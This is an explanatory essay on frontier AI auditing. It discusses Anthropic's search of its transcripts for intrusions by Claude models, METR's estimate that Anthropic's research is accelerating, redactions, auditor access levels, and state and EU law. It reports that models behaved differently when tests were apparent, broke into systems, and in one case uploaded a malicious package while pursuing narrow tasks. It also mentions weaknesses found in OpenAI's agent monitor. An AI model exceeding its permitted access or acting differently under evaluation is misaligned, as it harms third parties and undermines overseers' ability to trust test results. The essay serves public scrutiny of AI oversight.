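Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on safety tests. Ajeya Cotra works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

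A model that seems to detect a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, the people running the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models might have been more careful if they hadn't been told they were in a simulation. Auditors can check for both effects by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, though those records contain customers' private messages and don't show what a model would do in situations that haven't come up yet.

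### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions on 30 July 2026 and published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in September. All three happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

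Anthropic blamed more than the faulty connection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the intrusions, and the one AISI had reported, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the incidents it reviewed in September, the company found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

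It is hard to tell whether Anthropic found every incident. Its first search, which used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January, in the missed set.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported no others "of similar or worse severity".

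Anthropic's search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would do the same about 6 percent of the time, so the result can't rule out a miss rate of about half. The test was also generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search. An outside auditor could hide 60 realistic examples among the transcripts without telling the company where they were. If the search found all 60, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that the search catches at least 95 percent of incidents like them.

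Anthropic also decided which incidents were severe enough to count, and used Claude to look for Claude's misconduct. Neither choice means the result is wrong. People could not read all 9.2 million transcripts, but they could read a random sample of a few thousand that Claude had dismissed.

OpenAI has had such incidents too, and the European Commission has begun to take an interest in them. The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not establish that either company broke the law. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover tests like these because it exempts research.

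### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

A different risk is that AI models speed up the work of building better models, and a company's systems then improve faster than anyone can check them. METR's largest published examination of a developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI has sped up this work at Anthropic.

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3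 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate.

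Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the rest of this judgement is much less certain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research overall may speed up by less than that, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster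 may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The internal data included scores for newer, unreleased models, which outsiders could not have found, and these made a lasting change in pace more likely. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not just finding what they expected.

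METR did not accept payment from Anthropic, but used free access to its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies, a pressure that even unpaid auditors face.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration.

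Unlike readers of the Australian Ombudsman's report, METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. But they can't check whether METR weighed the evidence well. The index scores are the easiest for them to judge, and the 80 percent is much harder.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. If that is true, publishing the information could worsen the problem METR was studying. The same information is commercially valuable, so withholding it also serves Anthropic's business interests. In late November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote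 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

Anthropic's agreement does not settle much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company is about to sell shares. It may therefore welcome an independent body's announcement that its products are improving twice as fast, but it may also fear the regulation that such a finding invites.

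According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also limited the investigation by dropping one check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The public therefore has no independent figure for that division, which bears directly on Anthropic's claims about safety.

### The disagreement over the August risk report

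In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR read both the public version and a longer private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

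The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

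Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But the data were too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and readers who saw only the public version could not tell that the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

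Anthropic moved towards METR's view within days. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic and METR still disagree about how much had already happened by the summer.

METR had been harsher about an earlier report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes that report as relying substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the level of risk. A reviewer can recognize that a sample is too small without a mature science of AI risk.

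### From querying a model to working inside the company

Much of the argument about auditors' access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as anyone can with a public chatbot. White-box access lets the auditor see and change the numbers inside the model. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

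An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, and can retrain a copy to see whether it has dangerous abilities it normally doesn't show. Records of the developer's tests can reveal bad results the company never published.

These kinds of access are hard to rank because an auditor can have more of one and less of another. METR saw internal records at Anthropic that no customer could see, but neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. It could judge how fast scores were rising, but had to trust that Anthropic had run the tests properly.

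METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR drafts of its risk report, with and without redactions. A year later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

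Outside researchers working inside a company can find things they would miss if they only requested documents. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

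### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for how such audits should work. It calls for outside auditors to use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

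A credible audit would also examine the whole company, not just the products it sells. A model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses only internally can still break into someone's computer, and a test of the public chatbot would not reveal that risk.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit can prove.

| Level | What the auditor relies on and can conclude | Feasibility and use |
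|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information; mainly describes one system | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
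| 4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The information an auditor needs depends on the level and subject of the audit. It can include the model's internals, training methods, the allocation of computing power, decision records and staff interviews. By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic had some features of the second level, but it covered only one risk, and the company could decline individual requests.

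Australian officials deceived an Ombudsman who had legal powers to demand evidence, so the fourth level is not excessive. Until someone works out how to reach that level, every frontier audit has to assume some honesty on the company's part, and the auditor should say so.

A credible audit also needs independent auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company can't seek out a lenient one. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Anthropic has partly similar criteria, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

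Companies could correct factual errors before publication but could not influence the conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of another Anthropic risk report and listed the differences between its two reviews, which helped readers check for such influence.

Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would expire automatically when one of them changed, for instance when the company released a new model. This would have been useful in the Snap case.

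The proposal has many authors from organisations that would benefit from it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which evaluate or certify products. These authors also know the practical difficulties better than most, and they acknowledge that no one can yet do the most demanding audits.

### What the law requires

American developers have so far agreed to most outside audits voluntarily. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Three states and the EU go further than these voluntary commitments.

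| Law | Dates | Disclosure | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No annual audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit, starting in 2028 |
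| EU, AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents to the Commission | The Commission can evaluate models itself |

New York's duties apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California's law also protects whistleblowers, who could tell a regulator about evidence a company had withheld from its auditor. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

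Reporting deadlines help only once a company has noticed an incident. Anthropic found the January 2026 intrusion in August, so a deadline of three or 15 days would have made little difference to when anyone heard of it. An auditor who regularly checked the company's searches might have found the intrusion sooner.

Developers also write their own safety frameworks, so an audit that checks only whether a company followed its framework has the same weakness as the FTC's privacy assessments. As with New York City's hiring audits, the value of the Illinois audits will therefore depend heavily on the criteria auditors use and how much of the result the public sees.

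The European approach differs most from METR's arrangement with Anthropic because the Commission does not need a developer's consent. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer facing these penalties has a much stronger reason to answer questions than one that invited an auditor in.

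### Objections to frontier audits

Every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. A stolen model could end up with people who would remove its safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but regards both attacks as near misses.

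These attacks are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. A frontier developer has thousands of secrets that an auditor doesn't need to copy. METR's staff at Anthropic already use company equipment, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see certain files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies share secrets with financial auditors and with the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

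Audits also take money and staff time. METR's acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks, plus Anthropic staff time. That is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. Auditing all four kinds of risk every year would take far more and could be a serious burden for a small developer, which is an argument for New York's revenue threshold.

Cotra's more fundamental objection is that the science of how AI systems might escape human control is so new, and companies' safety claims are so vague, that auditors often have nothing precise enough to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR pointed out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show which one is more dangerous.

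Cotra proposes that outsiders investigate important questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other researchers could then disagree with an auditor's interpretation instead of having to trust it, and would notice if the auditor was incompetent or too friendly to the company. She concedes that complete openness is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

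Her argument conflicts with Anthropic's redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the public gets a summary and the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full report. A regulator who had read METR's full report could at least tell the public whether the missing evidence supported the conclusion. It could also judge whether each redaction protected a real secret, which Anthropic alone now decides.

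There are also few qualified auditors. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, investigated incidents at OpenAI and placed staff inside Anthropic. A mistake in its methods could affect how the public sees two of the largest developers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Training enough people will still take years, and Illinois requires its first audits in 2028. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which has discussed evaluating Anthropic's models, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

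A weak audit could be worse than none if the auditor reports only that a company passed, because people relax when they hear that someone has checked. The danger is smaller, and the company would find the report much harder to use as advertising, if the auditor reports that the model did nothing dangerous in 1,000 tests, that the true rate of dangerous behavior could still be as high as 0.3 percent, that the model may have detected the tests, and that the company chose which records to hand over.
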